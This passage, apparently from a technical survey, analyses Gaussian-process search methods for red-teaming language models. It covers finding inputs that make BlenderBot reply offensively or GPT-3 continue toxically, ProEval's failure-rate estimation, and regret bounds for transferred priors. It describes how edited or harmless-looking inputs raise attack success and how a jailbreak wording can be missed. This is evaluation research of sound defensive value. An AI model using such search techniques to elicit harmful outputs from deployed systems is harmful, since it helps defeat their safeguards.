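Here g(x) measures how many words and word pairs x shares with the failures found so far, and λ is a weight rather than the failure threshold. The program raises λ when the failures become too alike and lowers it when they are more varied than required. The acquisition rule is expected improvement:

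EI(x) = E[max(L(x) − L⁺, 0)]

L⁺ is the best value of L among past tests, with every past score capped at 0, the failure threshold. The cap prevents one extremely offensive reply from making it harder for other failures to count as improvements, so the rule is suitable for collecting many failures, whereas ordinary expected improvement is designed to find the single worst.

The table gives the share of 20,000 queries that made BlenderBot fail. "Ranking" means testing, without a GP, the inputs that the classifier rates as most offensive in themselves. The last column shows a version that may also replace up to three words in an input.

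| Input pool | Pool size | Random | GP search | Ranking | GP search with input rating | GP search with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by Bloom | 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 12.4% | 39.1% |
| Generated by OPT-66B | 500,000 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 41.5% | 52.5% | 70.8% |
| ConvAI2 | 116,000 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 44.0% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 41.3% |
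| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 63,000 | 25.2% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% | 65.2% |

The plain GP search found between two and thirteen times as many failures as random testing. Some of the low percentages understate its success because the pool had too few failures to find. About 1.1% of the inputs in ConvAI2 fail, which is about 1,280 inputs, so no method that only selects from the pool could have exceeded 6.4%. The GP search found 860 of them, or about two thirds.

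Ranking is the closest method in these experiments to a transferred prior mean, because it predicts which inputs are likely to fail before the target model has answered anything. On the OPT-66B pool, it found almost four times as many failures as a GP search that learned from 20,000 replies. But the classifier scored the input and the reply together, so an offensive input could raise the score by itself. In the GPT-3 experiment, the classifier scored only the model's continuation, and ranking did worse than random selection, with 24.0% toxic continuations against 34.1%. A GP search that used the same input ratings as one feature among others reached 59.1%, since it could learn from the results how the ratings related to failure.

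Lee and colleagues also removed all the offensive inputs from two pools and reran the searches. On the Bloom pool, BlenderBot failed 0.6% of the time with random testing, 3.1% with ranking, and 6.4% with GP search using the input rating. With edits, the rate was 15.6%. These failures are harder to find and more interesting because harmless-looking inputs cause them.

A search that maximises a classifier's score will also find inputs that the classifier misjudges, so crowd workers rated 500 of the ConvAI2 test cases from the editing version. The classifier flagged 224 of them, the workers flagged 186, and both flagged 131. By the workers' judgement, 42% of the cases the classifier flagged were false alarms, and it missed 55 failures. The search still did far better than two methods that generate new inputs with a language model, since the workers flagged only 48 cases from each.

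Each run reuses GP settings only from its own previous step, so no information passes from one target model to the next. A run on GODEL, for example, uses nothing from an earlier run on BlenderBot with the same pools. Those earlier runs, with 20,000 scored inputs for each pool, could have served as source runs.

### Estimating a failure rate with ProEval

Huang and colleagues tested 16 models: six from Google, five from OpenAI, four from Anthropic and one from the Qwen family. They used nine benchmarks of 700 to 2,000 items each. Five test reasoning or knowledge, including GSM8K (school mathematics) and GQA (questions about images). The other four, including the Jigsaw collection of online comments, ask models to rate content for safety. A model fails on an item in these four when it disagrees with human raters. All scores are 0 or 1.

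The experiments cover three situations. In the default one, the target model has results on other benchmarks, and the evaluator uses those results to pick source models that behave similarly. In the second, the target model is new and has no earlier results, so the evaluator uses all the other models as sources. In the third, the benchmark is new and no model has results on it.

In the first two situations, the evaluator can use score features with a linear kernel. The prior then amounts to a simple assumption about the target:

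f(x) = μ(x) + Σᵢ wᵢ (yᵢ(x) − μ(x)) / √(N−1)

Here yᵢ(x) is the score of source model i on question x, μ(x) is the average score over the N source models, and each weight wᵢ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The assumption is that the target behaves like the average source model plus a weighted mix of the individual source models' deviations from that average. If this holds, a handful of tests can be informative about the whole benchmark, because with 15 source models the tests have to determine at most 14 independent quantities, however many questions the benchmark contains.

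The table shows the error in the estimated failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash after testing 1% of each benchmark. The middle columns use the transferred prior in the default situation, first with randomly drawn tests and then with tests that the variance-reduction rule selected.

| Benchmark | Random sampling, no prior | Prior, random tests | Prior, selected tests | Prior, selected tests, new model |
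|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| SVAMP | 0.065 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| StrategyQA | 0.062 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| MMLU law | 0.063 | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| GQA | 0.052 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Jigsaw | 0.053 | 0.033 | 0.016 | 0.028 |
| ToxicChat | 0.064 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| DICES | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.038 |
| DIVE | 0.108 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.048 |
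| Average | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.015 | 0.019 |

Most of the improvement comes from the prior, which reduces the average error from 0.067 to 0.027 with random tests. Selecting the tests reduces it further, to 0.015. The columns with selected tests again show single runs, so differences of a few thousandths on one benchmark mean little.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is also a favourable example. The same comparison gives average errors of 0.065 and 0.023 for GPT-5, and 0.060 and 0.045 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Search with a transferred prior can do worse than random sampling when the target behaves very differently from the source models.

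On average, the savings largely disappear on new benchmarks, but individual results vary widely. With untrained prompt features, the error for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.003 on ToxicChat, 0.016 on GQA, 0.134 on StrategyQA and 0.260 on DICES. The last two errors are more than twice those of random sampling.

### How close the prior is before any test

If most of the improvement comes from the prior, the natural baseline is the prior mean with no tests. Huang and colleagues do not report this baseline. Their comparison of ways to choose source models includes a "leave-one-out prior", but that method also uses 20 tests.

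For some benchmarks, we can reconstruct the missing baseline. One version of ProEval rounds every predicted score to 0 or 1 before averaging. If every score rounds to 0, the estimated failure rate is zero, so the error equals the target model's true failure rate. Several rounded variants with different priors have an identical error of 0.054 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on ToxicChat, which strongly suggests that its true rate is 5.4%. By the same reasoning, the other 15 models have rates between 3.8% and 6.3%, with an average of 5.2%. Guessing that average for Gemini 2.5 Flash without running any tests would have given an error of about 0.002, the same as ProEval's error after 15 tests.

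The tests helped more on GSM8K. The reconstructed failure rate there is 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the other models average about 10% because a few of them failed far more often. Guessing that average would have given an error of about 6 percentage points. With all the other models as sources, 13 or 14 tests reduced the error to 1.7 points. But the other models' median is about 3.7%, so guessing the median would have given an error of only 0.5 points.

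Random sampling is a weak baseline when there are so few tests. With 14 tests, it can only give estimates of 0%, 7%, 14% and so on. If the true rate is 4.2%, no estimate can be closer than about 3 percentage points, and most of the time the estimate is zero.

The reconstruction also affects how to interpret the headline result that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples to come within one percentage point of the true failure rate. Huang and colleagues report that score features often reach this accuracy after one or two tests. A single pass or fail gives very little information about a failure rate, so in those cases the prior must have been nearly right at the start. Source runs do provide this benefit, but mostly for models that fail about as often as their predecessors, and an evaluator usually tests a new model to find out whether it does.

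### Comparison with active testing

Active testing, the main alternative for estimating an average from few labels, uses a predictive model called a surrogate to choose which inputs to test. It corrects for the uneven selection by dividing each observed score by the probability of choosing that input, which keeps the estimate unbiased even if the surrogate is poor. Bayesian quadrature instead fills in the untested scores with the GP's predictions, so its estimate depends directly on the prior.

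Huang and colleagues compared ProEval with four versions of active testing, whose surrogates they trained on the results of 11 other models. The four versions' average errors on Gemini 2.5 Flash were between 0.071 and 0.081, slightly worse than random sampling. The correction for uneven selection probably explains this. If the surrogate gives a question a tenth of the usual chance of selection and the target model fails it, that failure counts as ten and adds 0.67 to the failure rate estimated from a sample of 15. Fifteen tests are too few for such jumps to average out.

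These baselines used logistic regression and random forests. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the surrogate by giving a language model examples in its prompt. This surrogate can be smaller than the target and needs no updating during the tests, and the paper reports that it leads to good choices of test inputs even without the target's predictions. The paper also provides an estimate of the method's error from a single run, which evaluators need because they do not know the true rate. Comparing ProEval with this kind of surrogate would be a harder test than the comparisons Huang and colleagues ran.

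*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) offers an unbiased method for generative tasks that needs no training. Neyman allocation, a classical rule for sampling from a population divided into groups, gives each group a number of tests proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its scores. If 50 tests are split between a group of 900 inputs with a 1% failure rate and a group of 100 with a 50% rate, proportional sampling gives the smaller group 5 tests, while Neyman allocation gives it 18. Nobody knows the standard deviations in advance, but the paper reports results close to those of an ideal version of the rule. Source runs are an obvious place to get estimates of the standard deviations.

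Other methods reuse past evaluations to choose a fixed set of test questions. DISCO, from 2025, selects the questions on which source models disagree most. Huang and colleagues object that using a fixed set means assuming the target will fail where the source models did. Fluid Benchmarking, also from 2025, adapts the questions to the target's answers but summarises the target with one ability score. Two models with the same score can have quite different failures, so the score is of little use for finding them.

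### Finding failures with ProEval

The discovery experiments use Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target and allow 100 tests per run. The questions are either yes/no questions in the style of StrategyQA or word problems in the style of GSM8K. In the simpler version, the level-set rule selects questions from a fixed pool. In the generated versions, it selects a few example questions from the pool, and Gemini 3 Pro writes a new question in the same pattern. A topic-guided variant also assigns a subject to each new question. It treats choosing the subject as a bandit problem, balancing subjects that have produced failures against subjects it has rarely tried.

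Huang and colleagues used only prompt features here, either "raw" (without the trained encoder) or "tuned" (with it).

| Method | StrategyQA style: failures | Tests to first failure | GSM8K style: failures | Tests to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From the pool* | | | | |
| Random | 17.3% | 9.3 | 7.0% | 11.7 |
| Level-set rule, raw | 48.0% | 3.0 | 30.0% | 4.0 |
| Level-set rule, tuned | 46.0% | 4.0 | 28.0% | 4.0 |
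| *Generated* | | | | |
| No guidance | 30.3% | 3.7 | 7.3% | 27.0 |
| Random examples | 22.3% | 4.3 | 6.3% | 27.3 |
| Selected examples, raw | 40.3% | 3.0 | 27.7% | 4.3 |
| Selected examples, tuned | 33.0% | 2.0 | 20.7% | 7.7 |
| Topic-guided, raw | 26.0% | 4.3 | 31.3% | 3.3 |
| Topic-guided, tuned | 33.0% | 4.7 | 20.7% | 6.7 |

Within the pool, the level-set rule found 2.8 times as many failures as random testing on StrategyQA and 4.3 times as many on GSM8K. For generated questions, using selected examples with raw features yielded almost four times as many failures on GSM8K but only a third more on StrategyQA.

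The topic-guided variant with raw features did worse than unguided generation on StrategyQA, at 26.0% against 30.3%, despite the paper's claim that its methods consistently outperform unguided generation. Chance could explain the difference. Huang and colleagues describe ten runs per method, but every failure rate and time to first failure in the table above is a multiple of a third, allowing for rounding. Averages of ten runs would almost never produce that pattern, so the figures probably come from three. Three runs would mean 300 tests per method, which makes the difference little more than one standard error.

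The unguided questions were also much more alike. They scored 0.57 on a measure of embedding spread, compared with 1.00 for the topic-guided questions, so some of the unguided failures may be near-copies of one another. An evaluator who wants distinct failures could reasonably prefer the topic-guided questions despite their lower failure rate. Huang and colleagues combine this measure with the spread over topics in a single diversity score and describe 0.90 or more as highly diverse. However, their formula halves a number that is already at most 1, so the score can't exceed 0.75, and the topic-guided results of 0.73 and 0.74 are close to that maximum.

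Tests with other models support the general result. With GPT-5 as the target, the tuned topic-guided variant caused failures on 18.9% of StrategyQA-style questions, compared with 5.1% for unguided generation. With GPT-5 as the generator and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, the rates were 43.2% and 15.1%. Guided generation caused more failures in every comparison except the one at 26.0%.

The choice of examples probably matters. On StrategyQA, the result was 40.3% with selected examples and 22.3% with random ones, and both prompts instructed the generator to mimic the examples' reasoning pattern. The difference on GSM8K is larger, at 27.7% against 6.3%, but it may partly reflect the prompts, because only the one for selected examples included that instruction.

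The paper is less clear about how the examples were selected. According to the main text, they are the inputs with the highest acquisition values, which the target had not necessarily answered, but the appendix describes them as problems the target had already answered incorrectly. The algorithm also starts with some initial results on the target, and the paper does not state how many or whether they count towards the 100 tests. If the generator saw known failures of the target, tests made before the count began contributed to its success.

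### Whether the generated failures are real

Generated questions have no answer key, so the generator's own answer serves as the reference. Four of ProEval's authors checked these answers by solving 80 randomly chosen questions. The generator, Gemini 3 Pro, had answered 72 correctly. On five of the other eight, the target model gave the same wrong answer, so the experiment wrongly recorded a pass. On two, the target gave a different wrong answer, and on one it gave the right answer with flawed reasoning. Huang and colleagues conclude that their failure rates are lower bounds.

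That conclusion holds for the sample as a whole, but the 80 questions came from both guided and unguided generation, and the check does not give separate error rates for the two. Guided methods ask the generator for harder questions, which may lead it to write more ambiguous or contradictory ones.

One published example of a discovered failure is a question with no correct answer. In it, Peter is 40, and in five years he will be twice as old as Quinton was three years ago, which makes Quinton 25½. But Quinton is also half as old as Peter was when Quinton was born, which makes him 13⅓. No reply to this question could show that the target reasons badly about ages.

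### What the source runs contributed

None of the discovery baselines uses the same GP and acquisition rule without source runs. The random baselines have no GP, so the results show the combined effect of modelling the target's failures during the search and starting from other models' results. Modelling the target's failures could be enough to produce the gains. Without source runs, Lee and colleagues found two to thirteen times as many failures as random testing, and ProEval's gains on the fixed pools are within that range. Lee and colleagues had far more queries, but ProEval's target also failed far more often than BlenderBot did on most of their pools. At a failure rate of 17%, a search without source runs finds its first failure after about six tests on average, which leaves more than 90 tests to make use of it.

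The closest available comparison is between tuned features, which necessarily depend on the source runs, and raw features, which may not. Raw features found more failures in five of the six pairs in the table. Huang and colleagues do not state what prior mean the raw version used for discovery. In their estimation experiments, raw features had the same errors on all seven shared benchmarks as an ablation with a neutral prior and no pre-training. If the discovery runs with raw features used the same neutral prior, the best results in the table did not depend on other models' evaluations.

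They also did not test score features for discovery, even though these features produced nearly all the large gains in estimation. For a new model on an established benchmark, the evaluator already knows which questions earlier models failed. Testing those questions first, without a GP, would be a simple and perhaps strong baseline. Huang and colleagues found positive correlations between every pair of models on StrategyQA and SVAMP, so questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the others.

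The discovered failures are reasoning errors, and it is plausible that different models find the same reasoning problems hard. It is less obvious that models share jailbreaks or unsanctioned agent actions, which may depend on how each developer trained its model. The four safety benchmarks do not show whether they do, because they measure how well a model's ratings agree with people's, and a model can rate toxic comments as people do and still write them when asked.

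The failures were also common. With a failure rate of one in a thousand, 100 random tests have about a 10% chance of finding a failure. If the fourfold gain on GSM8K carried over, that chance would rise to 33%. Even that is optimistic, because the search has little data to guide it until it finds its first failure.

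## Regret bounds when the prior is estimated

ProEval's experiments cover a few target models, but a regret bound limits the loss for every target that meets its assumptions. An evaluator could use such a bound to work out how many source runs make an estimated prior nearly as good as the true one. Wang and colleagues proved a bound of this kind in their 2018 paper. Huang and colleagues later used a related result to analyse ProEval's estimate of the failure rate.

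### The 2018 theorem

The pool contains M inputs, and each of N source functions has a score on every one of them. The source functions and the target's score function are independent draws from a single GP, whose mean and kernel nobody knows. Each observed score includes normal noise of unknown variance s², and no input has a prior variance above c. The evaluator uses the average source score at each input as the prior mean and the sample covariance of the scores as the kernel. Suppose that

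N ≥ T + 2 + 4 log(6/δ)

Then, with probability at least 1−δ, a search of T tests with an upper confidence bound has

simple regret ≤ η √( 2cρ_T / (T log(1 + c/s²)) + s² )

Here ρ_T is the most information that T tests can give about f, and η depends on N, T and δ. The full bound also subtracts a small term. The probability is over the draws of the source functions and the target, and over the noise.

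The condition on N is hard to meet. At δ = 0.1, a single test needs at least 20 source functions, and a search of 100 tests needs at least 119. ProEval's 16 models would therefore be too few for even one test at that δ. They would be enough for one test if the evaluator accepted a 23% chance that the bound fails, but they would not be enough for more than six tests at any δ below 1.

These counts also assume that the source functions are independent, but many AI models share a developer, training data or an earlier version. If 16 models come from four families of four, and scores within a family have a correlation of 0.5 around the overall mean, the average of the 16 scores is only as precise as the average of 6.4 independent models.

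### From the estimated covariance to the regret bound

The proof starts from the distribution of the sample covariance. With normal data, this is a Wishart distribution, the matrix version of the chi-squared distribution that describes the sample variance of a single quantity. Conditioning on t test results uses up t degrees of freedom. At an input fixed in advance, the estimated posterior variance equals the correct value times a chi-squared variable with N−t−1 degrees of freedom, divided by N−t−1. Its typical relative error is √(2/(N−t−1)), which is 10% for N = 200 and t = 10, and 33% for N = 119 and t = 100.

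A tail bound then limits the error in the estimated variance. When the search chooses test t, let b = log(6/δ)/(N−t). With high probability, the estimated variance is between 1−2√b and 1+2√b+2b times the correct value. For N = 200, t = 10 and δ = 0.1, these limits are 0.71 and 1.34. The condition on N keeps the lower limit above zero. Without it, the estimated variance at a poorly understood input could be close to zero, and the search would then not explore there.

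The estimated posterior mean is also wrong by some amount. Wang and colleagues bound this error by ι posterior standard deviations, with the noise variance included. To allow for both errors, they widen the confidence band and use the multiplier

β = (ι + √(2 log(3/δ))) / √(1 − 2√b)

The numerator adds the error in the mean to the usual width of the band, and the denominator compensates for a variance estimate that is too small.

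With this multiplier, the regret argument is close to the one for a known prior. It uses the test at which the posterior variance was smallest. The search selected that input over x⋆, so the upper confidence bound there was at least as high as at x⋆. If the confidence bands at both inputs contain the true scores, f(x⋆) exceeds the score at the tested input by at most η√(σ² + s²), where σ² is the posterior variance at the tested input. As the smallest of T variances, σ² can't exceed their average, and the information gain limits their sum.

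The information gain has an exact form:

ρ_T = the maximum over sets A of T inputs of ½ log det(I + k(A)/s²)

where k(A) is the matrix of covariances among the inputs in A. If every input is unrelated to the others, each test gives the same amount of new information, ρ_T grows in proportion to T, and the bound does not fall. If scores vary along only d directions, ρ_T grows roughly as d log T. With c = 0.09, s² = 0.01 and d = 14, a search of 100 tests must include one whose posterior standard deviation was 0.15 or less, down from 0.30 before testing.

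This argument works poorly for the pool of 500 unrelated groups from the first section. The most informative 100 tests there come from 100 different groups, so ρ_T/T stays constant until the search has visited all 500. A learned mean that ranks the failing group near the top affects the bound only through c, because a better mean leaves less variance for the kernel to describe.

### What the estimate costs

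The increase in the regret bound from estimating the prior shrinks as 1/√(N−T). For N = 200, t = 10 and δ = 0.1, the published formula gives a multiplier of 3.8. The multiplier falls to 2.6 as N grows without limit, the value the same proof would use if the evaluator knew the prior.

However, the formula for ι published in 2018 contains an algebraic slip that makes ι too small. To predict the score at x, the evaluator must estimate a weight for each of the t test results. As in a regression with t predictors and N observations, this adds an error variance of about t/N times the remaining variance, but the 2018 formula has a term of order t/N² instead. Huang and colleagues quote a 2024 version of the lemma that has the larger term. The table gives the multiplier for the tenth test under each version, at δ = 0.1.

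| Source functions | 2018 formula | With the later lemma |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 | 15.8 |
| 200 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Unlimited | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Much of this increase in the bound comes from the method of proof. The bound on ι contains a factor of 1/√δ because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance of an error and not the shape of its distribution. The errors here are close to normal when N is much larger than t, so a sharper argument could replace that factor with one that grows only logarithmically in 1/δ.

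The proof also has a gap in its treatment of x⋆. Its confidence limits hold for an input chosen in advance, but x⋆ is defined as the input where f turned out highest, so its score is likely to be unusually far above its mean. Srinivas and colleagues allow for this with a multiplier that grows with the pool size M, but the 2018 bound does not include M.

The gap matters even in a simple case. Suppose a million inputs have independent scores with prior mean 0 and variance 1, tests have almost no noise, and there are so many source functions that the estimated prior is effectively exact. The highest of the million scores averages 4.9. The theorem bounds the regret after one test by 5.2 with 90% probability, but the true regret exceeds 5.2 more than a third of the time. The natural repair is to require the limits to hold at all M inputs at once. For 1,319 inputs, this raises the known-prior multiplier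 from 2.6 to about 4.6. If the proof still relied on Chebyshev's inequality, the repair would also multiply ι by √M, or about 36.

The experiments in the 2018 paper are more encouraging. In simulation, a robot chose one of 162 grasps, with scores from 1,800 earlier planning problems as source runs. With 1% of the source data, the equivalent of 18 problems, the method did as poorly as an older transfer method. With more data, up to 10%, it beat both that method and a search with a standard kernel. Results were similar in a harder task with 1,000 candidate inputs and 1,500 source problems. Wang and colleagues also report that the method worked well with 60% of the source scores missing, although their theorem assumes a complete table. However, evaluators of AI models can't generate source problems by the thousand, as robot planners can.

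### Why the bound stops at the noise level

If the kernel is one for which ρ_T/T tends to zero, the regret bound tends to zero when the prior is known, but to a constant proportional to s when the prior is estimated. The source scores contain noise with variance s², so the diagonal of their sample covariance estimates the prior variance plus s². Without a separate estimate of s², the evaluator can't tell how much of that total is noise.

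Including the noise variance in the exploration bonus affects the search as well as the proof. Suppose the prior variance is 0.09 and the noise variance is 0.01. A fully explored input should get no bonus, and an untested one should get 0.30β. With the noise included, the explored input gets 0.10β and the untested one gets 0.32β, so the untested input's advantage shrinks from 0.30β to 0.22β. The search may therefore return to a known moderate failure when it should be exploring.

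With the same variances and δ = 0.1, the bound approaches 0.44, not zero, as the numbers of source functions and tests grow without limit. For N = 200, T = 100 and scores that vary along 14 directions, the 2018 formula gives a bound of 1.6. If scores lie between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1.6 is uninformative.

If the evaluator also has to identify the worst input from noisy scores, Wang and colleagues allow an extra regret of 2s√(2 log(1/δ)), which is 0.43 in the example above. Repeating the most promising tests reduces this loss but uses up the budget.

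The noise level matters less when the prior depends on features of the inputs. In this version of the theorem, every score function is a weighted sum of K known features, and each source function has scores on M ≥ K inputs. The evaluator estimates the K weights for each source function by regression, which averages out much of the noise. The noise variance left in the fitted scores averages s²K/M over the source inputs. With 100 features and 1,319 inputs, its square root is 28% of s.

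This second version is closer to a search over new prompts, but it requires features that describe every score function exactly. Wang and colleagues warn that they have no guarantee for features learned by a neural network, although they used such features in their experiments on continuous inputs. In the later HyperBO paper, they extend the method to any type of GP and report near-zero regret bounds without a known prior, but they still assume that the source functions and the target are independent draws from one GP.

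### ProEval's bound on the failure rate

Huang and colleagues apply the same type of result to an average. Let Ŝ be the failure rate that ProEval estimates after t tests, and let S̃ be the estimate that someone with the true prior would make from the same tests. Their theorem assumes that N is much larger than t. It holds that Ŝ equals S̃ on average, and that with probability at least 1−δ

|Ŝ − S̃| ≤ a √(κ + s²)

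a² = 4M (t + 1 + 2√(t log(4M/δ)) + 2 log(4M/δ) − 2/N) / ((N − t − 2) δ)

where κ is an upper limit on the prior variance.

The GSM8K experiment used M = 1,319 questions and about 13 tests. With N = 16 and δ = 0.1, a is about 1,770. For a failure rate near 4%, √(κ + s²) is about 0.2, so the bound allows an error of about 350 on a quantity between 0 and 1. But ProEval had at most 15 source models for each target, because the sixteenth was the target. At N = 15 and t = 13, the denominator is zero and the bound is undefined.

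Adding source models tightens the bound slowly. Huang and colleagues write that the bound becomes informative if N grows faster than M, and suggest that developers could reach N > M by counting every checkpoint and training configuration as a source model. But with 1,320 source models, a is still 49, which allows an error of almost 10. Limiting the error to 0.1, or 10 percentage points, would take about 12.6 million source models. Checkpoints from one training run are also far too similar to be independent draws.

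The factor of *M* is avoidable. It arises because the published proof limits the error at each of the *M* inputs and then averages those limits. Applying Chebyshev's inequality directly to the average removes it, because the average's error variance can't exceed the largest error variance at any single input. For 16 source models, this reduces *a* from 1,770 to 25, which is still too large to be useful. For 1,320 independent source models, it reduces *a* from 49 to 0.7, and the error limit becomes 14 percentage points. Huang and colleagues note that their estimates are much more accurate than their bound, and part of the difference arises because the proof is looser than necessary.

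In this theorem, "unbiased" means that the errors in Ŝ relative to S̃ would average to zero over repeated draws of new sets of source models from the shared GP. The error can still be large for one particular set of 15 models. The theorem also compares Ŝ with S̃ rather than with the target's true failure rate, so a complete error limit would have to add the uncertainty that remains in S̃ after 13 tests. If the target comes from a different distribution, S̃ is the wrong quantity to estimate, and the unbiasedness of Ŝ does not limit its error relative to the true failure rate.

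ProEval also departs from the conditions of the proof. By default, it chooses source models whose past results resemble the target's, so they are not independent draws. Its scores are 0 or 1 rather than normally distributed. The 2018 proof obtains an unbiased posterior mean by inverting the sample covariance of the tested inputs, which already includes the noise, whereas ProEval adds a noise variance before inverting. This makes the calculation possible when there are more tests than source models, but it also pulls the predictions towards the source average, so the proof no longer shows that they are unbiased.

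### Priors learned over a sequence of tasks

An organisation that evaluates one model after another can improve its prior with each evaluation. *No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits* (Basu, 2021) analyses this situation for Thompson sampling, which draws one possible score function from the posterior and tests the input that scores highest under it. The paper's method, AdaTS, runs on m tasks with n tests each. In the linear case, each score function is a weighted sum of d known features, and each task's weights come from a normal distribution with an unknown mean. AdaTS keeps a probability distribution over that mean and updates it after every task.

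Basu's 2021 paper requires the evaluator to know more than the 2018 theorem does: the noise variance, the covariance of the weights, and the normal distribution from which the unknown mean is drawn. Only the mean has to be learned. The paper leaves open whether an efficient version exists for an unknown covariance, which determines which inputs fail together.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the expected regret summed over all tasks has three parts:

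m√(dn) + √(dmn) + dm

The search would incur the first part of the bound even if the evaluator knew the prior, and the second is the regret added by having to learn it. The third comes from a few forced tests in each task, which keep the estimate of the mean improving in every direction. Dividing by mn gives the average loss per test. With d = 14, n = 100 and m = 20, the parts are 0.37, 0.08 and 0.14. With 200 tasks, the second part falls to 0.03 and the others stay the same. More source tasks bring the regret closer to that of a search with the true prior, but not below it.

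The gain depends on how much the tasks share. In one of Basu's simulated settings, the unknown mean has a variance of 0.25 in each direction, and tasks vary around it with a variance of 0.01. For a method that treats each task separately, the total variance is 0.26. With noise variance 1 and 200 tests per task, learning the mean halves the leading term of the per-task bound. If tasks varied as much as the mean does, the gain would be much smaller.

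A new task improves AdaTS's estimate of the prior mean more than extra tests on an old task do. When AdaTS updates its estimate of the mean at one input, a past task with k tests there gets the weight k/(kv + s²), where v is the variance between tasks and s² is the noise variance of one test. For v = 0.09 and s² = 0.01, the weight is 10 after one test and approaches 11.1 as more tests are added. If one model has been tested once at an input, testing a second model there doubles the total weight, while repeating the test on the first model adds at most 11%.

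Basu compares AdaTS with MetaTS, a method that Kveton and colleagues proposed for the same setting. MetaTS draws one guess of the prior mean at the start of each task and keeps it until the task ends. Its regret from learning the prior grows as √m·n², compared with √(mn) for AdaTS. In a simulation with 20 tasks of 200 tests, AdaTS had about 30% less regret than MetaTS, and its regret was close to that of a search with the true prior. The difference between the two methods was larger when the prior mean was more uncertain, because a bad guess then misdirected MetaTS for a whole task.

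An earlier method by Cella and colleagues (2020) uses upper confidence bounds to learn the mean weights of a linear bandit. According to Basu, analyses of this kind use a stronger notion of regret, which doesn't average over possible priors, but they often lead to cautious algorithms. A guarantee about the model being tested is more useful to an evaluator than one about the average model.

### What a bound for rare failures would need

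The 2018 theorem assumes normally distributed scores, so its bound can be false for rare pass/fail failures. Under the flat prior for a one-in-a-thousand failure rate, a score has a standard deviation of about 0.03. With unlimited source functions and δ = 0.1, the theorem limits the regret after one test to 0.16. Pass/fail regret is either 0 or 1, so this bound implies at least a 90% chance that the first test finds a failure, when the actual chance is 0.1%. Under a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, a score of 1 would lie more than 30 standard deviations above the mean.

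Wang and colleagues also analyse a rule that compares each input with a known upper limit on the score. Its bound reflects the problem better because it gets worse as the failure becomes more surprising. The bound's constant includes the number of standard deviations between the mean at x⋆ and the limit. In this example that number is about 32, so the bound is slightly above 1 after one test and is useless as a guarantee.

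Even with a different distribution for the scores, a problem would remain, because δ also covers the draw of the target. Suppose one target model in 50 has a dangerous failure and the others have none. A search that always misses the failure has zero regret on 98% of targets, so it satisfies any bound with δ = 0.1. Averaging over tasks, as in Basu's analysis, hides the failure in the same way. The evaluator needs a guarantee conditional on the target having a failure region, for instance one covering at least a share p of the pool.

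For pass/fail scores, such a guarantee would limit the number of tests before the first failure. Random search already has one, since 2,995 tests give a 95% chance of finding a failure when p is 0.1%. A theorem about a transferred prior would have to improve on that number using quantities that the evaluator can estimate. The most direct such quantity is the rank that the source average gives to the target's highest-ranked failing input. If that rank is 40, the evaluator finds a failure within 40 tests by working down the list, even if the GP's variances are badly wrong. The theorem would then have to relate this rank to the number of source models and to how often they share the target's failures. If the target has several unrelated faults, the theorem would also need to cover the highest-ranked failing input for each fault.

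## What a wrong prior does to the search

The guarantees for estimated priors assume that the target's score function comes from the same GP as the source functions. If it does not, the prior is misspecified, and adding source runs only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution. The mean can be wrong, the kernel can correlate unrelated inputs, and the prior variance can be too small or too large. A few test results correct some of these errors, but others can last for the whole search.

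### A confident mean changes slowly

A wrong prior mean directs tests to inputs that the target passes. In the first section's pool of 500 groups, a badly wrong mean nearly doubled the average number of tests, even though the search left each group after the target passed one test there. With a small prior variance, the search may stay in each group much longer.

Suppose an input has prior mean 0 and prior variance v, and the noise variance is s². After n observed failures there, each with a score of 1, the posterior mean is

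nv / (nv + s²)

This reaches 0.5 when n = s²/v. With s² = 0.1, that takes ten failures if v = 0.01 and one if v = 0.1. In the first case, a true score of 1 would be ten prior standard deviations from the mean, so the formula treats most of the early failures as noise.

The GP's slow update matters more for untested inputs similar to a known failure than for the failure itself, which the evaluator has already seen. If every pair of inputs in a group has a correlation of 0.8, with v = 0.01 and s² = 0.1, the target has to fail on 13 of them before the estimate for the next one reaches 0.5.

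A mean that is too high is just as persistent. Suppose two unrelated inputs have the same v and s². The target passes the first, but several source models failed it, so its learned mean is 0.3. The target fails the second, which has a learned mean of 0. With β = 2, the upper confidence bound is 0.5 for the first input and 0.2 for the second. Each pass lowers the first input's bound, but it takes 24 passes to bring it below 0.2. If v were 0.1, the second input's bound would start at 0.63 and a single pass would lower the first input's bound to 0.60, so the search would test the second input next. An evaluator can forbid repeated tests, but the search could still use many tests on close variants of the first input.

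### A wrong kernel generalises to the wrong inputs

A kernel can miss a relationship between inputs. Each result then provides information about too few inputs, and the search loses much of its advantage over random testing. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) simulated this error with six possible choices, in two groups of three whose scores were highly correlated within each group. Each search had ten tests. One method learned the prior mean from earlier tasks but assumed that the six choices were unrelated, and its performance levelled off well below that of a search with the correct prior. Another method also learned the covariance and came close to the correct prior, but only after 5,000 earlier tasks.

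The opposite error is a correlation in the prior that the target does not share. It can make the search exclude a failing input. In the first section's example, A and B were two wordings of one request, with a correlation of 0.8. After a pass at A, the upper confidence bound at B was 0.42. A level-set search with λ = 0.5 and β = 2 would then exclude B without testing it, even if B is the wording that works as a jailbreak.

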